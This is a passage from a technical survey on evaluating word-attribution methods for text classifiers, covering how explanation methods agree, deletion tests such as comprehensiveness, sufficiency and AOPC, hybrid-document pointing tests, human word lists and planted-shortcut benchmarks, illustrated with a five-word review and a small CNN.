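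Text length changes what counts as a high overlap. Two random lists of $k$ words from a text of $n$ words share a fraction $k/n$ on average, which is half for 5 words out of 10 but about 1% for 5 out of 400. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of text summarisation, lets $k$ depend on article length, which keeps the chance level steady if $k$ is a fixed share of the words. *PLEX* (2025) shows the risk of ignoring chance. Its method for explaining classifiers built on large language models chose the same top word as LIME in nearly 80% of sentences. The overlap was 55% for two words and about 50% for three, then rose steadily. Any two rankings overlap completely once $k$ reaches the length of the sentence, so the rise need not mean a growing consensus, as the paper interprets it.

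Rank correlation over all the words has the opposite weakness, because it gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two methods give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words, which all score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of words, is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99.

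They therefore recommend Pearson's correlation, and add that it was consistently higher than tau in their experiments. The example is convincing, but the higher values don't support the recommendation, because the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.64 corresponds to a tau of about 0.44, and one of their comparisons gave 0.64 and 0.43. Pearson's correlation can also hide disagreement, since one dominant word can bring it close to 1. Reporting it together with the overlap of the top few words is more informative.

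### What the disagreement studies found

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two SHAP variants on 500 texts from each of five datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Average agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages exclude comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant, where agreement is high by design. On film reviews, LIME and integrated gradients agreed fairly well for the LSTM (0.65) but hardly at all for DistilBERT (0.11).

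Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on an LSTM that classified news by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orderings of the same 11 words would score about the same, but the measure is so strict that this result is not very informative. Feature agreement between the plain gradient and gradient × input was 0.61, well above the chance level of roughly 0.25. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

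In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion, gradient × input and an attention-based method on a transformer with about 400 million parameters. They measured the overlap between each pair of methods' top 20 words with the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The average was 0.27, so two methods typically shared eight or nine of their 20 words. SHAP and LIME overlapped most, with an average of 0.31, and SHAP and the attention-based method overlapped least, with an average of 0.19.

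They conclude that explanations agree better where the classifier is more accurate. But they compared the methods on only five abstracts, one per category, so differences between categories could be differences between individual texts. Jukić and colleagues, who used whole test sets, found very low agreement for the texts that were easiest to learn. This could be partly because an easy text may contain many redundant clues, and the methods distribute importance among them differently.

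| Study | Network | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neely and colleagues | LSTM | Kendall's tau | 0.43 on average |
| Neely and colleagues | DistilBERT | Kendall's tau | 0.11 on average |
| Krishna and colleagues | LSTM | Same word at same rank, top 11 | mostly below 0.1 |
| Jukić and colleagues | LSTM, DeepLIFT against integrated gradients | Pearson's correlation | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3 | Jaccard index, top 20 | 0.27 on average |

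None of these studies measured how well the methods' rankings agree on a convolutional text classifier. The only convolutional network Krishna and colleagues tested was ResNet-18, an image classifier. On that network, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP when both scored large patches, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient on single pixels. Siwek and colleagues applied three methods to a text CNN, and Atanasova and colleagues included a text CNN in their diagnostic study, but both scored each method separately rather than comparing the rankings.

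Results from other networks are an uncertain guide to how well these methods agree on a text CNN. Agreement was higher on the simpler of Neely and colleagues' two networks, and a one-layer CNN is simpler still, so the methods may well agree better on it. On long reviews with a lot of redundant praise, though, max pooling could make gradients and Shapley values disagree strongly. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found, on data that included news texts, that even which pairs of methods disagree most can change from one model to another. It is therefore better to measure agreement directly on the CNN being explained, which takes little computation for every method except Shapley values.

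### What agreement is evidence of

The argument for using agreement as a check is that methods make different errors, so a word that they all rank highly is more likely to matter. *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one true ranking of its inputs for a given decision, so if two methods produce different rankings, at least one is unfaithful.

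Neely and colleagues reject this because a ranking heavily compresses what a model does, and several different rankings may be equally faithful. The five-word review supports their view, since the share of "great" (2.0) and its removal effect (0.45) are both correct, and rankings based on each are faithful to the network in different ways.

In a more extreme case, correct answers can diverge even further. Suppose a long review uses "superb" ten times, at least seven words apart, among words that neither filter responds to. Filter A's pooled response and the class score are both 1.8.

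| Method | Each "superb" gets |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.8 for the one that the filter pools, 0 for the rest |
| Occlusion | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.18 |
| LIMSSE, fitted to the class score | 1.8 |

Gradient × input shows which word the network used, and occlusion shows that no single word was necessary for the prediction. The Shapley value divides the credit equally among the words, and LIMSSE shows what each word would contribute on its own. None of these results is an error, but a user who expected all four methods to measure the same "importance" would conclude that at least three are broken.

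Agreement can also mislead if the methods miss the same effects. On the review, gradient × input correlates with occlusion at 0.97, higher than either does with the Shapley values, partly because both give zero to "superb" and "but". Some methods agree because they are nearly the same calculation, as LRP and gradient × input are on a text CNN. Jukić and colleagues report a correlation of 1.00 between DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant on their LSTM. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods could easily have differed. "Slow" gets −1.2 whether we remove it from the full review or from any part of it, which is good evidence that its effect doesn't depend on the other words.

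People often have no good way to resolve a disagreement between attribution methods. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline and the way a method alters the input. The first step is therefore to apply every method to the same output, such as the class score, with the same baseline. The second is to run LIME or Kernel SHAP twice on the same text. If the two runs disagree, the method needs more samples before its results can be compared with another method's. In a one-layer text CNN, the remaining differences usually have a traceable cause. For example, if a word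 like "superb" has a large Shapley value but a gradient of zero, its window probably produced the second-highest activation for some filter.

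## Testing a ranking by deleting words or features

Comparing two rankings shows whether they agree, but not whether either one reflects what the network did. A deletion test checks a single ranking against the network itself. If the top-ranked words really support the predicted class, deleting them should lower the class score faster than deleting words at random. The usual procedure has five steps:

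1. Rank the words of each test text once, while the text is intact.
2. Delete the top-ranked word, usually by setting its embedding to zero, and run the network again.
3. Delete the next word on the list, and continue without re-ranking.
4. Plot the output against the number of deleted words.
5. Repeat with words in random order, several times, and compare the curves.

The output can be the class score, the probability or the accuracy over many texts. Accuracy is the least sensitive of the three, because it changes only when a text's predicted class changes.

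### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area under the curve

Two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, have become standard. Both start from a rationale $R$, the set of words that an explanation picks out, such as the top few in a ranking. With $P$ for the probability of the predicted class, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the text without the rationale and $x_R$ for the rationale alone,

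$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(x) - P(x_R)$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the network's prediction depended on those words. Low sufficiency is good because it means the words were enough by themselves. A negative value of either means the network became more confident.

Both depend on how many words the rationale contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average them over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a text of $N$ words deleted one at a time, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, write it as

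$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ words in the order})\bigr]$$

Deleting words from the top of the ranking down measures comprehensiveness, and deleting them from the bottom up measures sufficiency, since only the top-ranked words remain at each step.

Some researchers instead report the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) computes this area from accuracy using the trapezoidal rule. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the top-ranked parts first. In work on image classifiers, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get one number.

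These numbers are hard to interpret without the random curve for comparison. For a BERT-based network on e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, the gradient ranking had a sufficiency of 0.472 (lower is better) and random word scores had 0.487, so the ranking was hardly better than chance. On film reviews, the gradient ranking was clearly better, at 0.112 compared with 0.330 for random scores.

### Deleting words from the five-word review

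In "great cast superb but slow", gradient × input ranks "great" first and "cast" second. Deleting "great" lowers the class score from 1.3 to 0.85, and then deleting "cast" doesn't change it. Deleting "superb" after "great", instead of "cast", lowers the score to −0.7.

Computing gradient × input only once misses "superb", whose attribution starts at zero. Recomputing it after every deletion gives the order "great", "superb", "cast", "but", "slow", and no other order lowers the score faster. Shapley values give the same order without recomputing.

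| Ranking | Order of deletion | Class score after each deletion | Average drop | Average drop, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, computed once | great, cast, superb, but, slow | 0.85, 0.85, −0.95, −1.2, 0 | 1.39 | −0.60 |
| Shapley values | great, superb, cast, but, slow | 0.85, −0.7, −0.95, −1.2, 0 | 1.70 | −0.50 |
| Gradient norm | great, slow, cast, superb, but | 0.85, 2.05, 2.05, 0.25, 0 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
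| Random, average of all 120 orders | | 1.36, 1.28, 1.06, 0.67, 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The last two columns are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, computed from the class score instead of the probability. The gradient norm has worse comprehensiveness than random deletion because it ranks "slow" second, and deleting "slow" raises the score to 2.05.

The best ranking also depends on the measure. Shapley values have the highest possible comprehensiveness, 1.70, and gradient × input has the best possible sufficiency, −0.60. Keeping "great" and "cast" is enough to maintain the score because they supplied its positive part. But to lower the score, we also have to delete the word that contributes in their place when they are removed.

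The order in which tied words are deleted can also change the result, even though the attributions are the same. "Superb" and "but" both score zero under gradient × input, and deleting "but" before "superb" lowers the average drop from 1.39 to 1.08. It is safer to average over several random orderings of the tied words, or to stop deleting when no words with positive scores remain.

### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

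The main deletion experiments on text CNNs come from Arras and colleagues, who compared LRP with squared gradients. They used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on twenty topics, and trained three networks, with filters of width 1, 2 and 3, which all classified about 80% of the test posts correctly. For the deletion tests, they took the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and zeroed out up to 50 words in each. They ranked the words in each post once, before deleting any, and averaged the results of random deletion over ten runs.

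There were three experiments:

| Posts | Class explained | Words deleted first | Expected effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True class | Highest scores | Falls |
| Misclassified | True class | Lowest scores | Rises |
| Misclassified | Predicted class | Highest scores | Rises |

In the second experiment, deletion should remove the words that count against the right answer, and in the third, the words that count towards the wrong one. LRP had the strongest effect in all three experiments, with every filter width. An earlier paper, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), reports the first two experiments for filters of width 2. In the first, squared gradients did clearly better than random deletion but worse than LRP.

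Squared gradients failed in the second experiment because the words they rank last are the ones no filter used. In the five-word review, deleting the two lowest-ranked words, "superb" and "but", leaves the score at exactly 1.3, whereas a random choice might have deleted "slow".

Signed scores did better than squared gradients in the experiments, but the results don't show how close either came to the best possible ranking. With 50 deletions and no re-ranking, words like "superb" could have kept many posts in the right class.

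In the first experiment, accuracy fell faster for filters of width 2 and 3 than for width 1. Arras and colleagues call this weak evidence that the wider filters use word pairs and triples, since deleting one word also disturbs its neighbours. That seems reasonable, but they also warn that deleting words can affect different classifiers very differently, which makes their curves hard to compare. They gave this warning about comparing CNNs with a support vector machine, but it may also apply to filters of different widths.

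### Removing embedding columns and filters

Deleting a word removes its own contribution, but it can also change what the other words in the same window contribute. In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) made this their main objection to deleting words, and they removed features from inside the network instead. They first removed embedding columns, setting one number in the embedding to zero for every word in the text at once. They scored each column by adding up its attributions over all the words, and compared LRP with the signed gradient (the raw derivative).

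Removing a column does not test a ranking of positions, because a method could rank columns well but words badly. In the five-word review, removing the first column erases "great", "superb" and "slow" together. Gradient × input predicts the resulting drop of 0.8 exactly, but this doesn't show whether "great" should rank above "superb".

For a CNN with filters of width 3, 4 and 5 on Yelp reviews, the figures below are the accuracy that remained, so lower is better.

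| Columns removed | Positive reviews: random | Signed gradient | LRP | Negative reviews: random | Signed gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 98% | 44.5% | 99.05% | 98.40% | 99.05% |
| 100 | 96.3% | 97.9% | 6.7% | 96.6% | 98.85% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 92.7% | 96.4% | 2.1% | 92.35% | 98.05% | 95.65% |

LRP did very well on positive reviews. On negative ones, removing the 150 columns that LRP ranked highest did less damage than removing 150 at random. Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, but they leave the negative reviews out of their summary.

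One possible explanation is that the network predicts a default class when it has too little evidence. If the default is negative, removing evidence changes the predictions for positive reviews to negative but leaves those for negative reviews unchanged. The other two-class dataset, a bank's reports on its customers, fits this explanation if the default is high-risk. After 150 columns were removed using LRP, accuracy was still 89% for high-risk customers but only 6.02% for low-risk ones. As with input reduction, running the network on an empty text would show which class is the default.

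Xiong and colleagues also removed whole filters, and here LRP and the signed gradient gave similar results. Accuracy on Yelp was 59.7% after removing the seven filters ranked highest by LRP, 63% after removing the top seven by signed gradient, and 99.3% after removing seven at random. The results are probably similar because a filter's response after ReLU is never negative, so its gradient and its contribution always have the same sign. Numbers in an embedding can be negative, so one with a positive derivative may either help or hurt the class.

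A third dataset, of complaints about financial products, had eleven classes. Xiong and colleagues took 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to bank accounts, and ranked the filters by the difference between their attributions for bank accounts and for credit reporting. Removing the top 15 filters moved 287 of the complaints to credit reporting when the ranking used LRP, and 319 when it used the signed gradient. When they ranked the filters by the attribution for bank accounts alone, only 83 moved there with LRP and 23 with the signed gradient. This supports explaining the difference between two class scores to show why the network chose one class over another.

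### Texts unlike the training data

The most common objection to deletion tests is that they run the network on texts unlike its training data. If the score falls, the network may have lost evidence, or it may be reacting to a broken sentence. The problem depends on how far the altered texts are from the training data. Edin and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether these texts look like nonsense to people, since faithfulness is about the network. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that sufficiency has the same problem. It is probably worse for short rationales, because keeping the top 5% of the words leaves hardly any text.

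*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how a developer could exploit deletion tests. Texts with words missing are easy to recognise, so the developer can add a detector for them and change the classifier's confidence only on the texts it flags. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while task F1 stayed at 58.2.

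A one-layer text CNN is probably less vulnerable than most networks to accidental effects of this kind. Zeroing one word changes at most $h$ responses of a filter of width $h$, and if the training texts had zero padding, the network was already trained on some partly empty windows. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

The best-known reply is to retrain the network after each round of deletions, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues introduced this for images in 2019 as ROAR (remove and retrain). Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text and found that it could make a faithful ranking look bad. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", such a ranking might pick only "great", but the retrained network can use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high. Their version, Recursive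 ROAR, therefore recomputes the ranking after each retraining, just as recomputing gradient × input finds "superb" once "great" is gone.

They masked 10% of the words at a time and measured the area between the random curve and the ranking's curve. They then divided it by the largest area possible, which a ranking would get if its first deletions lowered performance to the level of a fully masked text. Zero means no better than random:

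| Dataset and network | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, LSTM | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| IMDB film reviews, RoBERTa | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SST film reviews, LSTM | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| SNLI sentence pairs, LSTM | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| SNLI sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |

No method was best in every case, even among networks trained on the same data, so Madsen and colleagues advise testing each combination of network and task. They did not test a CNN, but text CNNs are small, so retraining one ten times would take little compute.

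Besides taking time, retraining has two drawbacks. It evaluates an architecture rather than the particular network being explained, because every point on the curve comes from a newly trained network. Masking can also leak the label to the new network. If the ranking marks "bad" as evidence for the negative class, masking removes "bad" only from negative reviews, so any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak can only make a ranking look worse than it is.

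*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids repeated retraining by fine-tuning the network once on texts with masked words. Masked test inputs then resemble the training data, and every point on the curve comes from the same network. Replacing random words with zeros while training a text CNN should have a similar effect, but it has to be planned before training, so it can't be used to test a network already in use.

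Other methods fill the gap left by a deletion with something realistic. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes ROAD, which fills in missing parts of an image instead of retraining, partly because the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. The same paper generates a new version of the input without the feature being tested and compares the result with random deletions of the same size. With text, a realistic replacement may restore the deleted evidence. For example, a language model filling the gap in "___ cast superb but slow" would quite likely produce another word of praise.

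### Dependence on the replacement

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted words. The review's class score is −0.7 if we replace "great" and "superb" with zeros, −0.24 if we replace them with the review's average embedding, and −0.95 if we remove them and close the gaps. Closing the gaps makes "cast" the first word of its window, where filter A does not respond to it.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) shows that what replaces a deleted feature can determine which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. Suppose the output is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, which is gradient × input, so gradient × input gives the best possible deletion order. Integrated gradients and occlusion give the same order because they compute the same quantity here. If we instead add random noise $\xi$ to the feature,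 the output changes by $w_i \xi$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$, so the plain gradient scores best.

The zero replacement used in most text experiments therefore gives gradient × input and LRP a built-in advantage over squared gradients. This makes the results of Arras and colleagues less surprising, but not wrong, since zeroing a word is a sensible way to test what it contributed.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from steps where the images were very unlike normal ones. Most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the images were still fairly ordinary. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic, so the researchers generated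 one designed to do both.

The simplest precaution is to try several replacements. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* defines its test for three, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two. For a text CNN, an obvious set would be zeros, the average embedding, and removing the word and closing the gap. Beating random deletion under all three is a much harder test for a ranking than beating it under one.

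### Comparing networks

One network can score higher than another without having more faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Each weight is its input's true contribution, so ranking inputs by weight is perfectly faithful in both models. Yet comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input.

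The highest possible score can differ even more in trained networks. On short Yelp reviews, it was about 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that had compared scores across models without allowing for this. Their remedy is to rescale each score between the worst and best possible orders:

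$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

For the five-word review, the limits are −0.60 and 1.70. Gradient × input gets 0.87, Shapley values get 1 and random deletion gets 0.45. Trying all 120 deletion orders is easy here, but the number of orders grows as $N!$. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which extends only the few best partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders per step, the search took about ten minutes on BERT for a 512-token text. News stories needed 1,000 partial orders per step, perhaps because several words had to be deleted together before the prediction changed.

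Normalisation often changed which network looked most faithful, but it seldom changed the order of the attribution methods within a network. It can't change that order on a single text, because every method's score goes through the same formula. So someone who only wants to choose between gradient × input and the gradient norm for one CNN can skip normalisation.

Other ways to normalise take less computation but have their own problems. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the score of a random ranking. This ratio is unreliable when the random score is close to zero, and in ERASER random comprehensiveness was 0.000 on one dataset and −0.001 on another. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) rescales sufficiency so that an emptied text gets 0 and a rationale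 that fully sustains the prediction gets 1. A rationale that makes the network more confident than the full text does also gets 1, so in the review "great cast" and "great superb" would tie.

### Tests that favour similar methods

A deletion test is a way of measuring importance, so it tends to favour methods that measure it similarly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* notes that a method which zeroes each feature and records the change in probability should in theory be unbeatable if the test also measures probability. The paper counts changes of predicted class instead, to weaken this advantage. The advantage is guaranteed only for the first deletion. In the review, occlusion gives "great" and "cast" the same score and does not find the best deletion order.

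Some attribution methods use a deletion test to produce their rankings. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains transformer classifiers by computing many candidate maps for a text, running a deletion test on each, and averaging the ones that do best. On AOPC, the averaged map beats the closest competitor by a factor of 1.30 on average. The maps may well be good, but part of that lead could come from selecting them with a test very close to the final measure. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* explicitly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. In image research, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM that outscored leading methods on such tests.

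Choosing a different measure does not settle the matter, because the measures conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. The review provides an example with two-word rationales and probabilities:

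| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| great, cast | 0.09 | −0.14 |
| great, superb | 0.45 | −0.10 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. Its value depends on how we change the input. If we remove one word at a time, Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.25 and gradient × input has 0.48. If we instead shrink one embedding at a time by 1%, gradient × input predicts every change in output exactly, and Shapley values do not.

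Another measure is the fraction of words we have to delete before the predicted class changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that do best on this measure can have the worst sufficiency. Here, too, Shapley values do best, since the class changes after we delete two of the five words, compared with three for gradient × input, but gradient × input has better sufficiency.

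Shanklin and colleagues think the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model, so whoever picks a test has to justify it by how the explanation will be used. They don't single out one of these measures as correct. Their case study is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which lists the main reasons. They find that the legal setting justifies some choices in a bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons but doesn't settle others. For a text CNN, sufficiency suits a user who wants to see which words could have produced the prediction by themselves. An editor who wants to know what to cut from a review to change its label needs comprehensiveness, and should recompute the ranking after each cut.

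## Testing a ranking against known evidence and human judgement

Most objections to deletion tests are about the damage they do to the text. Researchers can avoid this by giving the network a text in which they already know where the evidence is, and checking whether the ranking identifies it. The test can show something about faithfulness if they know where the evidence is because of how they built the text, but it mainly tests plausibility if they rely on people having marked the words that looked important.

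### Hybrid documents

Poerner and colleagues split their test texts into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time into hybrid documents. Each sentence keeps the label of the text it came from. The network classifies the whole hybrid, and the explanation method ranks the hybrid's words for the predicted class. The method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a sentence labelled with that class, and its pointing accuracy is the share of hybrids with a hit. Poerner and colleagues left out hybrids whose predicted class matched none of the ten sentences' labels. This removed fewer than 0.1% of the hybrids made from Yelp reviews, but 14% to 20% of those made from 20 Newsgroups posts.

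Treat "great cast superb but slow" as a short hybrid, with "great cast superb" taken from a positive review and "but slow" from a negative one. The network predicts the positive class, and both gradient × input and the gradient norm rank "great" first, which is a hit because the word comes from the positive review. Now suppose the final layer gives filter B a weight of −1.2 instead of −0.8. The class score falls to 0.7, so the prediction is still positive, but "slow" now has the largest gradient norm, 1.2, which is a miss for that method. Gradient × input still ranks "great" first because "slow" gets a score of −1.8.

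The CNN had filters of width 5, global max pooling and a linear final layer. Its pointing accuracies were:

| Method | Output explained | Yelp, 2 classes | 20 Newsgroups, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | class score | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Gradient norm | probability | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input | class score | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gradient × input | probability | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | class score | 0.87 | 0.89 |
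| Integrated gradients | probability | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| LRP | class score | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | class score | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Occlusion, one word | class score | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion, seven words | class score | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| LIMSSE | class score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Random word | | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The random baseline is high on Yelp because most of the sentences usually have the predicted label. If the two classes are equally common and the network always predicts the majority label, an average of 6.2 of the ten sentences have that label, so a random word would be a hit about 62% of the time. The same accuracy therefore means much less on Yelp than on 20 Newsgroups. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the gradient norm achieved 6% on Yelp and 73% on 20 Newsgroups, while gradient × input achieved 59% and 86%.

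The norm probably does so badly on Yelp because a strong word there is evidence for or against the predicted class, and the norm does not distinguish the two. With twenty topics, most words from the other sentences have little effect on the predicted class's score, so the word with the largest gradient is usually evidence for that class.

Gradient × input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT are within a point of one another when they explain the class score, as the formulas for a one-layer network predict. Explaining the probability instead raised gradient × input by nine points on Yelp but lowered it by eight on 20 Newsgroups. Integrated gradients did not drop on 20 Newsgroups, so the loss seems to come from measuring the probability's slope only at the full text. There, the gradient mostly reflects the difference between the predicted class and its closest rivals, and it can be tiny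 if the network is very confident.

### Why occlusion did worse than chance on Yelp

Occluding one word at a time scored only 0.61 on Yelp, five points below random choice. The experiment used thousands of hybrids, too many for this gap to be bad luck. Poerner and colleagues attribute the result to redundant evidence, but redundancy alone should only bring occlusion closer to chance. Occlusion must favour words from the wrong sentences to score below chance.

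One possible reason is that redundancy is uneven. When the network classifies a hybrid as positive, most of the sentences are usually positive, so a word of praise has many potential replacements, but a complaint has few. Removing a complaint can therefore change the pooled responses more. This change can lower the positive class's score, because Poerner and colleagues used a separate score for each class, and training constrains only the difference between the two. A filter that detects complaints can raise both scores, provided that it raises the negative one more.

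The two-filter network can show the effect. Give it the scores

$$S_{\text{pos}} = p_A + 0.4\,p_B, \qquad S_{\text{neg}} = 1.2\,p_B$$

The difference between the scores is still $p_A - 0.8\,p_B$, so every probability stays the same. Removing "great" lowers the positive score by 0.45, because pooling then selects "superb but" instead. Removing "slow" lowers it by 0.6, because filter B has no other window to pool. Occlusion therefore wrongly ranks "slow" first as evidence for the positive class. Gradient × input for the same score still ranks "great" first, with 2.0 against 0.6 for "slow". If we occlude words and measure the difference between the scores, "slow" ranks last.

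Gradient × input improved when used to explain the probability, which fits this account because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. However, Poerner and colleagues ran occlusion only on the class score, so their results can't confirm the account. They planned to replace the two scores with one in future work, which would remove the problem.

The reported figures for omission match those for occlusion in every CNN test. This is odd, because omission closes the gap left by the removed word and so creates new windows. The program may have performed the same calculation for both.

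### How far pointing accuracy measures faithfulness

The test needs no human judgement about individual words and leaves the sentences intact. However, it assumes that the network found its evidence in sentences with the predicted label. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, since a positive review can contain negative sentences and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. If a word of praise in a negative review led the network to predict the positive class, a faithful ranking would be counted as wrong. They therefore advise using the accuracies to compare methods, not as absolute measures of quality.

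Pointing accuracy checks only the top-ranked word, so it doesn't measure the rest of the ranking. A method can score a hit on every hybrid while giving zero to "superb" and every other word whose window came second. Gradient × input therefore faces an easier test here than in a deletion test, where such words matter after the first few deletions.

### Human word lists

Poerner and colleagues also used a benchmark that Sina Mohseni and Eric Ragan published in 2018. It has 188 newsgroup posts on medicine and electronics, each with a list of words that a person considered relevant. A method scores a hit if its top word is on the list. For the CNN, the hit rate was 0.79 for gradient × input, 0.74 for the gradient norm, 0.65 for one-word occlusion and 0.08 for a random word. At most 150 posts remained after Poerner and colleagues removed misclassified ones, so the gap between gradient × input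 and the gradient norm is only about seven posts.

A high score against an annotator's word list shows that a ranking is plausible, but a mismatch doesn't necessarily show that it is unfaithful to the network. In one electronics post, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad", which the annotator had left out. But 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection are in the electronics group, so a network trained on the collection could easily learn the name as a clue. If it did, LRP was right to mark the name, even though the mark counts as an error when scored against the list.

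Word lists can still reveal a problem with an attribution method when two methods differ sharply on the same network. On an LSTM, gradient × input for the class score reached only 0.14, while LRP reached 0.74, so the LSTM probably did use many of the listed words and gradient × input failed to find them. On the CNN, both methods reached 0.79.

Asking people to rate finished explanations, rather than list words themselves, adds another source of error. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, found biases in users' ratings of saliency maps. Their later benchmark compares the maps with regions that people marked as important.

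### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues gained firmer knowledge of the evidence by controlling what the network learned. They added made-up tokens to some of the training texts and set the label according to the tokens, whatever the rest of the text said. These altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
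- Two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They then tested the networks on texts that all contained a shortcut. Networks trained with the shortcuts got at least 99.7% right, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. The networks trained with shortcuts must therefore have relied on the planted tokens, and a faithful ranking should put those tokens first. The tokens mean nothing to a reader, so a method can't do well on this test just by producing a ranking that looks plausible.

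The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top one or two places of the ranking. Averaged over film reviews from two collections and Wikipedia comments, the results were:

| Network and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
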